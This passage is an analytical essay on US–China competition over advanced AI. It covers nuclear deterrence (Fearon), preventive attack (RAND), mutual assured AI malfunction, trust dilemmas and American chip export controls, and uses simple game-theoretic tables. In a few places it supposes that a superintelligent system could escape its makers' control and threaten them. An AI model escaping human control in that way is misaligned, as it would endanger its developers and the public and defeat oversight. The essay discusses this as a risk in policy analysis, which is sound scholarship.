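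"Superintelligence Strategy" distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, for example by using a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's power and water systems. A "strategic monopoly", the paper's term for a decisive strategic advantage, would overcome the deterrents too. AI might provide this advantage by making the oceans "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide, by locating mobile missile launchers on land, or by enabling a missile defence good enough to prevent any retaliation.

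There is little evidence that any of these possibilities would work. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that the United States invested heavily in the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War plan to shoot down incoming missiles, and never achieved an impermeable defence. They expect more from superintelligence because it would speed up all military research. They think a state that alone had it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

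### Why a nuclear state is hard to conquer

Unlike nuclear-armed states, the Aztecs had no way to strike back at Spain. James Fearon, whose theory of commitment problems opened this discussion, thinks such differences are decisive. His chapter *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* appeared in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He expects advanced AI to greatly affect economies and armies, but not to make it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a state with nuclear weapons.

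Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and 7% of the United States' population, and its economy is tiny by comparison. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it has not been able to force North Korea to give up its nuclear programme. He concludes that even huge economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

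Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. The outcome therefore depends at least as much on how much each side cares as on how strong it is. War remains possible, especially over places both sides value highly, such as Taiwan. But a state whose survival is at stake will usually bid more than one that merely wants to dominate it.

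Fearon says that to escape this situation, a state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and the attacker could never test the whole operation beforehand. Suppose the target has 300 warheads and the strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three would survive, and the chance of destroying all 300 would be about 5%.

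The attacker would also have to find the weapons. That requires sensor fusion, combining data from satellites, radar, underwater microphones and other sources into one reliable picture. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023; reviewed in Lin 2025), which argues that this problem may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers. The number of possible explanations for the data grows too fast, and more data can add to the confusion.

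The defender can deliberately make the problem harder. Geist describes "fog-of-war machines", which, according to a review in Insight Turkey, would combine false signals, radar deception and AI-generated fakes to mislead an enemy. Hendrycks and colleagues include such a machine among their possible superweapons, but it seems at least as useful for hiding missiles as for finding them. Geist's argument is limited because a problem can be intractable in general while many particular cases are easy, so an attacker might get by with good guesses. Much depends on whether the defender can keep producing hard cases.

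A cyberattack might disable an enemy's communications or its weapons. Fearon expects the damage to communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored. States can also isolate their nuclear systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the defender's sensors. A government could also smuggle small nuclear devices into a country, just as criminals smuggle in huge quantities of drugs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

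Fearon objects to the reply that superintelligence would find a way around each of these measures. If it could do anything the laws of physics allow, he argues, nobody could discuss policy sensibly. The only rational course would be to stop all such work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because people could not safely trust even their own government with such powers. He suggests instead that superintelligence would have limits. For example, no machine could know in advance the result of a coin that a general tosses in private to choose where to attack, and a brilliant weapon design would still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. He grants that effective mind control over a rival's leaders or officers would defeat deterrence, but considers this fanciful.

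### Where Fearon's case is weaker

Fearon treats a disarming strike and a perfect defence as separate routes, but a state could combine imperfect versions of both. If the attacker in the example with 300 warheads also had a missile defence that stopped nine in ten of the surviving warheads, the chance that none got through would rise from about 5% to about 74%.

Whether such odds would tempt anyone depends on the stakes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike. Leaving out the cost of preparing it, the condition is

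V > D(1 − π)/π

where π is the chance of complete success, V the value of winning and D the damage if the strike fails. With a 5% chance of success, winning would have to be worth about 19 times the damage of failure. With a 74% chance, it would have to be worth only about a third of it. Fearon has a good answer, which is that no leader could trust the 99% and nine-in-ten figures without a real test. The failures might not be independent either, since one unnoticed mistake could leave a whole submarine fleet intact. But his case then rests on leaders recognising how little they know.

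The defender may also adapt too slowly. The United States formally began building the first of its new Columbia-class submarines in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031 and expects the class to serve until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI might help an adversary find weaknesses in such forces faster than the United States could modify them. Fearon notes that the attacker faces delays too. A sensor network that could detect submarines throughout the ocean would take years to build, and the other side might see it coming. The defender has more reason to worry about attacks that need only new software, or about a rival whose factories have become far faster than its own.

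Countermeasures such as hiding nuclear devices in a rival's cities could preserve deterrence and still make the world more dangerous. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence might create new risks, and that fear of a first strike could do the most harm in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that AI might shorten the time for decisions or attack command systems before people could respond. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that states unsure of their ability to retaliate are more likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

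An AI lead could also bring large gains short of conquest. Fearon thinks the first state to use AI well on the battlefield might seize territory that its rival does not consider vital. Better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If one state could find every hostile program in its own networks while disabling the other's communications, its conventional forces might gain a large advantage, at least for a time. Fearon doubts coercion would work on vital matters, because the target could threaten nuclear escalation. That threat is much less believable in response to lost export markets or declining influence over neighbours.

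Such gains could create a commitment problem even if they fell short of a decisive strategic advantage. A moderate shift in power would rarely justify a nuclear war, but it might easily provoke trade restrictions or sabotage.

Rendall and colleagues criticise Fearon for seeming to discount superintelligence because it is hard to define or conceive of. They note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. The comparison is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it gives no reason to think any particular weapon would work. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks a large AI lead could weaken the threat of retaliation. Fearon's case seems strongest against the claim that an AI lead would allow the sudden conquest of a well-prepared nuclear power. It is weaker as a prediction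 that deterrence will survive decades of unequal progress. He also says he has no considered view on AI that pursues its own aims.

Fearon is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, or spread propaganda that destroys trust in government. The United States and China share an interest in preventing this, especially where terrorists might obtain such weapons. A government that accepted his account would have less reason to race, and its rival would have less reason to attack.

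### Does a decisive prize rule out agreement?

Suppose instead that Fearon is wrong and the first country to build advanced AI could dominate the rest. People who think this makes agreement impossible may mean that no promise could bind the winner afterwards, that no earlier deal could prevent the power shift, or that neither side would want such a deal.

The claim about binding the winner is the easiest to defend. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would constrain it once ordinary international pressure no longer worked. He offers one partial exception, which is that even a dominant United States might leave China alone because a confrontation would sacrifice trade, divert resources from its own growth and perhaps put some American cities at risk. China would then have to rely on American interests, which could change, but this might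 still be better than relying on a promise.

Even if no promise could bind a state with a decisive AI lead, an earlier deal might prevent any state from gaining one. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. A very good defence would have let its owner strike first without fearing retaliation. Neither country had to promise not to exploit such a defence, because the treaty kept both from building one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

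Such a deal has its own commitment problem, since either side might secretly cheat. But the cheating would begin while power was still fairly balanced. If the other side found out in time, it could resume its own programme or impose some other penalty, which it could not do once its rival was dominant. The deal is therefore feasible only if states can detect cheating early enough to respond.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that militaries want the capabilities it would ban, that no one could verify it, and that states would break it without a threat of force. These are serious objections to a pause that rests on goodwill, but they do not show that every preventive deal must fail. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves think the threat of sabotage could lead states to accept inspections. Any such deal may not last, though. Rendall and colleagues expect better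 algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor than a large data centre.

### Would states want to hold back?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating on its advocates' own assumptions. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival.

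If a rival's AI project would threaten a country's survival by succeeding, that country has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A state could avoid such an attack only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not see the project, or believed they might win the race themselves. Rivals that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no need to beat them. Such a large project seems unlikely to stay secret. And if a rival thinks it might win, the race is probably too close for anyone to risk slowing down for safety.

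The assumptions also make losing control of the AI more dangerous. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its makers if it escaped their control. A decisive lead probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people would probably lose control of AI if they let it improve itself at full speed with today's safeguards.

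Even a state that kept control of the system might not remain a democracy, because whoever directed it could dominate fellow citizens as easily as foreigners. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that an American victory would protect the liberal democracy that advocates cite as a reason to race.

They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather race whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, states need only enough confidence in each other. With the payoffs Katzke and Futerman use as an illustration, a state should hold back if it sees even a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. (The table in their paper appears to swap two of the payoffs. This figure follows their description in the text.)

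Their own numerical example is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad. Racing gives the United States a 90% chance of avoiding the worst outcome, and holding back gives it 80%, so it races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident in Chinese restraint. But if racing also carries a risk of catastrophic war above about 11%, holding back becomes the better choice, even with a 20% chance that China goes ahead.

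A slightly fuller example shows what the result depends on. Mutual restraint is worth 1 to each state, and disaster or domination by the rival is worth 0. Disaster includes catastrophic war and loss of control. A state that races alone wins unless the race ends in disaster. If both race, the overall risk of disaster is the same and each is equally likely to win. The table shows how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint before it holds back.

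| Chance that racing ends in disaster | If winning is worth the same as mutual restraint | If winning is worth 50% more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | It always races |
| 30% | 54% | It always races |
| 50% | 33% | 60% |

In the middle column, the states face a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman say, but solving it may take a great deal of trust. In two cases in the last column, they face a prisoner's dilemma instead. Katzke and Futerman avoid this by assuming states want only to survive. A government that also wants to dominate, or believes its rule would greatly benefit the world, might race even if it were certain its rival would not.

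Verification can help a deal hold even when the winner's promises are worthless. Suppose winning is worth 50% more than mutual restraint and the risk of disaster is 10%. If a state cheats, its rival may find out in time to restart the race on equal terms. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of that is above about 52%. If the risk of disaster is 30%, a chance of about 10% is enough to deter cheating.

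Katzke and Futerman assume that states understand the stakes, but a government might believe in the advantages of superintelligence without believing in the dangers. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration wants global AI dominance while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. Even officials who recognize the danger might take the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that leaders might accept a chance of disaster above 10% rather than fall behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A leader could also be attracted to a concentration of power that threatens democracy if they expect to hold that power.

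*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* challenges the idea that waiting is safer. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits normally survives because it can retaliate if attacked. In a race for a decisive advantage, the paper assumes, the loser cannot retaliate, and waiting does not reduce the chance that someone else causes a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to hold back alone, but it does not justify refusing a verifiable deal under which both sides hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

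Rendall and colleagues warn that racing could let a rival overtake the United States, cause a war, or lead people to lose control of the AI. They also doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public behaviour that clearly shows an attempt to build superintelligence first. Washington's decision to allow some sales of powerful Nvidia H200 chips to China suggests that it has not consistently treated the competition as a race either. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret plans, but if Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not racing, American talk of a race might persuade it to start.

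They recommend sharing research on AI safety even if broader agreements fail. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Such sharing requires no promise about what a future winner will do. But better safety methods could make racing more tempting even as they made it less dangerous. In the table, a state that expects a smaller chance of disaster needs more confidence in its rival before it will hold back.

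## The RAND studies of preventive attack: speed, size and uncertainty

Fearon's argument that an AI lead cannot overcome nuclear weapons helps keep the peace only if leaders believe it. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has published several studies of how a race for advanced AI might lead one state to attack another. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The study later appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

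Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in full in *Import AI 430*. The first is the expected power shift. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that advanced AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has more reason to think it can catch up.

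The second variable is how well an attack would work. If progress depends on a few enormous data centres, an attacker could hope to stop it by destroying them, so Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant facilities. The third variable is how much harm the attacker would suffer as a result. Leaders would have to believe that they could use force "while avoiding escalation to a general war that could guarantee the same fate", which is hard to believe when both states have nuclear weapons.

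The fourth variable is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger. Fearon's model assumes the stronger rival will make such demands, but real governments differ in how much they fear them. A rising state that can reassure the declining state, as Japan and Germany did in the 1980s, may avoid an attack even if the shift in power is large.

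The finding about monopolies would apply to the United States if it had the only advanced AI and China were about to catch up. The United States would then be the declining state, whereas in the usual picture China fears an American breakthrough. It would already know that the technology worked, and might be able to use it to make an attack more effective or to limit retaliation. A state attacking before anyone had advanced AI would have neither advantage. Even so, Truman let the American nuclear monopoly end without starting a war to preserve it.

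Hendrycks and colleagues are more alarmed. They expect that no superpower would accept a large disadvantage in AI, and that each would act to disable a rival's threatening project. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies predict different things. Burdette and Demelash call war unlikely, while Hendrycks and colleagues mainly expect sabotage. Another reason for calm, from Rendall and colleagues, is that officials with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. But officials could come to take it seriously. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges the American government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing such AI.

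Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders believe in its power. This creates a dilemma for their advisers, because explaining what AI might do could make an attack more likely. Under the framework, though, even a leader convinced that a rival's AI will be decisive has no reason to attack if the attack would fail or start a nuclear war.

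### How large a loss would justify the risk?

Suppose that a power shift will happen with probability r and would cost the declining state a loss of L. An attack would prevent the shift with probability e. It would also carry a probability q of nuclear war, which would add a loss of N. Leaving aside the attack's smaller costs, it is worthwhile if

reL > qN

The table shows how large the loss from the shift must be, as a share of the loss from a nuclear war, for an attack to make sense.

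| Chance that the attack leads to nuclear war | If the shift is certain and the attack is sure to prevent it | If each of these is only 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 120% |

In the last case, a government would have to consider the shift worse than nuclear war. Accepting even a 10% risk of such a war makes sense only if the shift would do at least a tenth as much harm as the war, which might kill many millions of people. Losing its independence might be that harmful to a country, but smaller losses would justify only milder measures, such as sabotage or trade restrictions.

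How much a state would lose depends on what advanced AI would let its rival do. CNAS argues that building it would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at an acceptable cost, and might fail. Delaney adds that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself give the United States supremacy. The shift in power depends on the gap in capabilities, so China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remains nearly as good. Two states could therefore both build extremely capable systems without either facing a loss large enough to justify an attack.

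### Slow shifts can also lead to war

Gradual progress in AI could lead to war even if power shifted only a little each year. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) shows that a relatively slow shift can cause war if it continues for long enough, and that the war may come only after some delay.

The reason is that the rising state can wait. Return to the declining state whose chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3, with war costing each side 0.1 per period. By fighting now it could secure 0.6 of everything in dispute, so in any peaceful deal it will give up at most 0.4. Once the shift is over, the rising state could secure 0.6 by force. If that moment is n periods away, the prospect is worth 0.6dⁿ to the rising state today, and it will not settle for less. No agreement can satisfy both states if

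0.6dⁿ > 0.4

In this version, the declining state makes the offers, as in Powell's model, so a single step of 0.04 would not cause war. But the steps add up, and the patience term d determines the maximum number of periods over which they can be spread and still lead to war.

| d | The longest steady shift that still leads to war |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 periods |
| 0.95 | 7 periods |
| 0.99 | 40 periods |

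If a period is a year, a government that values next year at 95% of this one would fight over a shift spread across seven years. Patience, which reduced how far power could safely shift in one period in the basic condition, here extends how far ahead a government looks for danger. Politicians who care mainly about the next election are less patient than this government, which helps keep the peace.

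War is delayed when both sides foresee a large shift in power that is still some way off. Suppose power will not change for six years and will then shift all at once. With d = 0.9, the future gain is at first worth only about 0.32 to the rising state, and both sides prefer peace. Three years before the shift, it is worth 0.44, and war breaks out. Years of calm competition over AI are therefore weak evidence that it will stay calm.

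Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect this within a decade, and a few say it has already happened. More than half of the experts surveyed also saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI reaching that level. At ten times the speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the earlier rate.

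Neither government seems to expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual. They value the use and spread of AI as much as the power of the best models, and see long-term advantages in open models even though these are less capable. CNAS found in August 2026 that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but did not guide Chinese AI research the way it guides Silicon Valley's. These beliefs make an attack unlikely for now, whatever the gap between American and Chinese models.

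### When doubt calms a rival and when it alarms one

Uncertainty about the harm from a rival's AI can make a government either less or more likely to attack, depending on what it expected before. Suppose a government would lose 15 units by attacking. If it is certain that it would otherwise lose 40 units to a rival's AI, it attacks. If it comes to think there is only a 30% chance of losing 40 units, and otherwise no loss, its expected loss from waiting falls to 12 and it holds back. A second government would also lose 15 units by attacking, but it is sure that it would lose only 10 by waiting, so it does not attack. If it then decides that waiting carries a 20% chance of losing 100 units, and otherwise no loss, its expected loss rises to 20 and it attacks.

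A government may also be able to wait for better information. Suppose it has a 50% chance of losing 40 units if it doesn't attack, and it will soon learn whether that loss is coming. Attacking, now or later, means losing 15 units. If it can still attack later, it loses 7.5 units on average by waiting, because it will have to attack only half the time. But if there is a chance w that the rival will by then be too strong to stop, the average loss from waiting is 7.5 + 12.5w. Waiting is better unless w is above 60%. A faster race raises w, so it can lead a government to attack now instead of waiting, even if the government's view of what AI can do hasn't changed.

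Uncertainty about AI will be hard to remove. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already broken into its computer systems. Both sides could then expect to win, which would add an information problem to the commitment problem.

In the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the period before advanced AI arrives, when states have to guess at each other's capabilities and at what would make the other fight, as the superpowers did from 1945 until the Cuban missile crisis. She expects faster progress to be safer, provided that outsiders can follow it through published test results and estimates of each project's compute. Once it arrives, advanced AI might help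 governments predict the effects of a blockade or sanctions, and rivals whose forecasts agreed would misread each other less often.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the speed of the competition is itself dangerous. Being first is valuable, so companies cut corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside experts now often get only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. States would face similar pressure. Brundage fears that automated forces could start a war before people understood what was happening, or that a government might strike because it believed its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless. The superpowers took many years to develop the ideas and contacts that made the Cold War somewhat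 stable, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

Kreps and Brundage have very different timetables for AI. In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long period of ambiguity that greater speed could shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable the ambiguous period would already be short, so further speed would do less to reduce misunderstanding.

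Her argument is also better suited to an information problem than to a commitment problem. Perfect forecasts would prevent a war that begins because one side underestimates the other, but they would not help a state that is about to fall far behind, which would only learn how little time it had left. Her proposal also requires states to reveal their progress, and she grants that a state that does so may suffer if its rival does not. An intense race would probably make states less willing to take that risk.

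Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that peace depends on what leaders believe, even if they are wrong. A disarming strike may be impossible, but a government that fears one may still attack first. He describes three ways to avert this, which correspond to the terms of the inequality for an attack. A state can protect its AI facilities, so that an attack is less likely to succeed (a lower e). It can threaten retaliation, which raises the cost of an attack, though this threat is hard to make credible when a covert cyberattack may leave no proof of who did it. Or it can reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology, so that the rival expects a smaller loss from peace (a lower L).

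In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour resilience over racing or slowing down. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. Preparing defences seems safer than hardening the industry, because it limits what a rival could do with its lead and so weakens the reason to attack that rival. Protecting a data centre makes an attack less likely to succeed but leaves the rival just as afraid of what the data centre will produce. A rival that sees the protection being built may attack before it is finished. Hiding the data centre instead would add to the uncertainty that Kreps wants to reduce.

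### Threatened sabotage in place of trust

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of preventive sabotage to create stability. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each superpower would know that if it made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert interference with model training to physical attacks on infrastructure. States would not need to trust each other's promises about how they would use superintelligence, because none would expect to reach it.

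This applies Debs and Monteiro's result about visible weapons programmes to AI, with sabotage taking the place of war. Because sabotage is less likely than an invasion to start a nuclear war, a nuclear power might actually carry out the threat. But sabotage also hurts its target less. In the earlier nuclear example, a 43% chance of attack was enough to deter a programme because the attack did so much damage. If sabotage destroys only the investment, its chance of success must be above 75% to deter the project. If it would also prevent the project's 25 units of civilian benefit, the figure is about 85%, compared with 58% for an attack.

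Such reliability may not be achievable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr has since restated their objections. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. The threat might also encourage a state to hurry, in the hope of reaching superintelligence before the attack came and using it to block the attack.

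Deciding when to act is also difficult. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because a government knows when an enemy has attacked it with nuclear weapons. AI progress has no obvious equivalent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* also says that a deterrence threat needs a clearly communicated line and a credible commitment to respond, and finds that the MAIM proposal falls short of the conditions for stable deterrence. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with growing suspicion and little certainty, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

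Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by striking first. Mutual assured AI malfunction would instead require each state to keep the ability to strike first and to use it before the other had done any harm.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage a dangerous AI project anyway. Their proposal is meant to add stabilising measures. This reasonably answers the charge that their doctrine would create the danger, since governments already sabotage rivals' weapons programmes without such a doctrine. But it does not make the threat more credible or the red line clearer. Whether these threats can produce stability depends mainly on whether states can agree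 beforehand on what would provoke sabotage, and agreeing would require some of the cooperation the proposal was meant to do without.

States might also sabotage each other routinely instead of only threatening to. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, a one-off prisoner's dilemma, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. So does letting the countries play repeatedly, although repetition often helps cooperation in other games because players can punish cheating. Cooperation to limit the spread of AI becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both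 countries, such as misuse or a loss of control. As with Katzke and Futerman's argument about racing, this result depends on governments taking those dangers seriously.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. His approach, which he calls "resilient equilibrium", combines this promise with better intelligence, continued investment and much stronger defences throughout society, because he accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. It depends on his expectation that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers one country complete dominance. Krainin's result makes gradual progress less reassuring than Mazarr suggests, because a state may still fight over a series of small losses if it expects them to continue. Continued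 investment may therefore matter more to the plan than the promise does. If it keeps the two countries close in AI capability, the small steps need not add up to a large shift in power, and neither country has much to gain by breaking its word.

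## American chip export controls on China as preventive action

An attack on a rival's AI programme is still hypothetical, but since October 2022 the United States has been trying to slow China's AI by restricting the chips that Chinese companies can buy and, more recently, rent. Chips are an obvious target because Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and only a few American, Dutch and Japanese firms make the machines needed to produce them.

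### Four years of changing rules

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced ones. Officials justified the rules mainly by citing China's armed forces, but Sullivan's aim was broader and was preventive in the plain sense of keeping a rival from catching up.

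Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800, China versions of its best chips with slower chip-to-chip connections, which fell just outside the limits. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to cover these too, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system with several tiers of countries and restricted exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Industry and American allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

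Policy on sales to China then changed several times. The administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and let Nvidia resume H20 sales three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200 if the United States received a quarter of the proceeds. BIS began considering applications case by case in January 2026 (ABC News, 2026, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*).

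The United States approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, including Alibaba and Tencent, but China restricted imports of the chip to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but has since stopped shipping them without saying why.

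Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to bring the limits on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Sellers now need a licence for any advanced chip they know will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, wherever the data centre is. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. As Morrison Foerster explains, the rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS feared that buyers would pass chips on to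 China, and it formally repeals most of the diffusion rule. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that BIS released the rule while Trump was preparing to meet Xi again.

### When slowing a rival keeps the peace

*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) uses the term "hassling" for preventive action short of war, defined as the limited use of destructive military force to reduce a power shift so that two states can go on bargaining. In 2007, for example, Israel discovered that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. It disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack and bombed the reactor, and no war followed. The formal model in *Hassling* (Schram 2021) shows that when a state's rise would rule out any peaceful bargain, hassling can avert a preventive war and leave both sides better off than the war would.

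Export controls can serve the same purpose as a preventive attack without destroying anything. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) shows that sanctions can smooth out a power shift that would otherwise lead to war. According to Peace Science Digest's summary of this research, *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, weak sanctions leave the military balance as it was, while very severe ones may drive the target to arm quickly or to attack before they take full effect. One of the historical cases is Iran, which depended on Western spare parts during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. By the end of the war, only 12 of its 500 helicopters could fly. China is a harder target because it makes its own weapons and, as it showed in 2025, can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which many foreign industries need.

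Severe measures can be as dangerous as weak ones. Suppose that the United States would win an open conflict with China with probability 0.6, that war would cost each side 0.1 per period, and that both value the next period at 0.9 of this one. If the declining state makes the offers, as in Powell's model, the United States can tolerate a sudden rise of up to about 0.26 in China's probability of winning before it prefers to fight, and China can tolerate an American rise of up to about 0.28.

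| Controls | Shift that follows | Declining state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | China gains 0.4 | United States | Conflict |
| Moderate | China gains 0.1 | United States | Peace |
| Severe | The United States gains 0.3 | China | Conflict |

Nuclear weapons raise both limits by making war more destructive, but severe enough controls could still turn China into the declining state. The moderate case also assumes that the controls permanently reduce China's gain rather than just delaying it.

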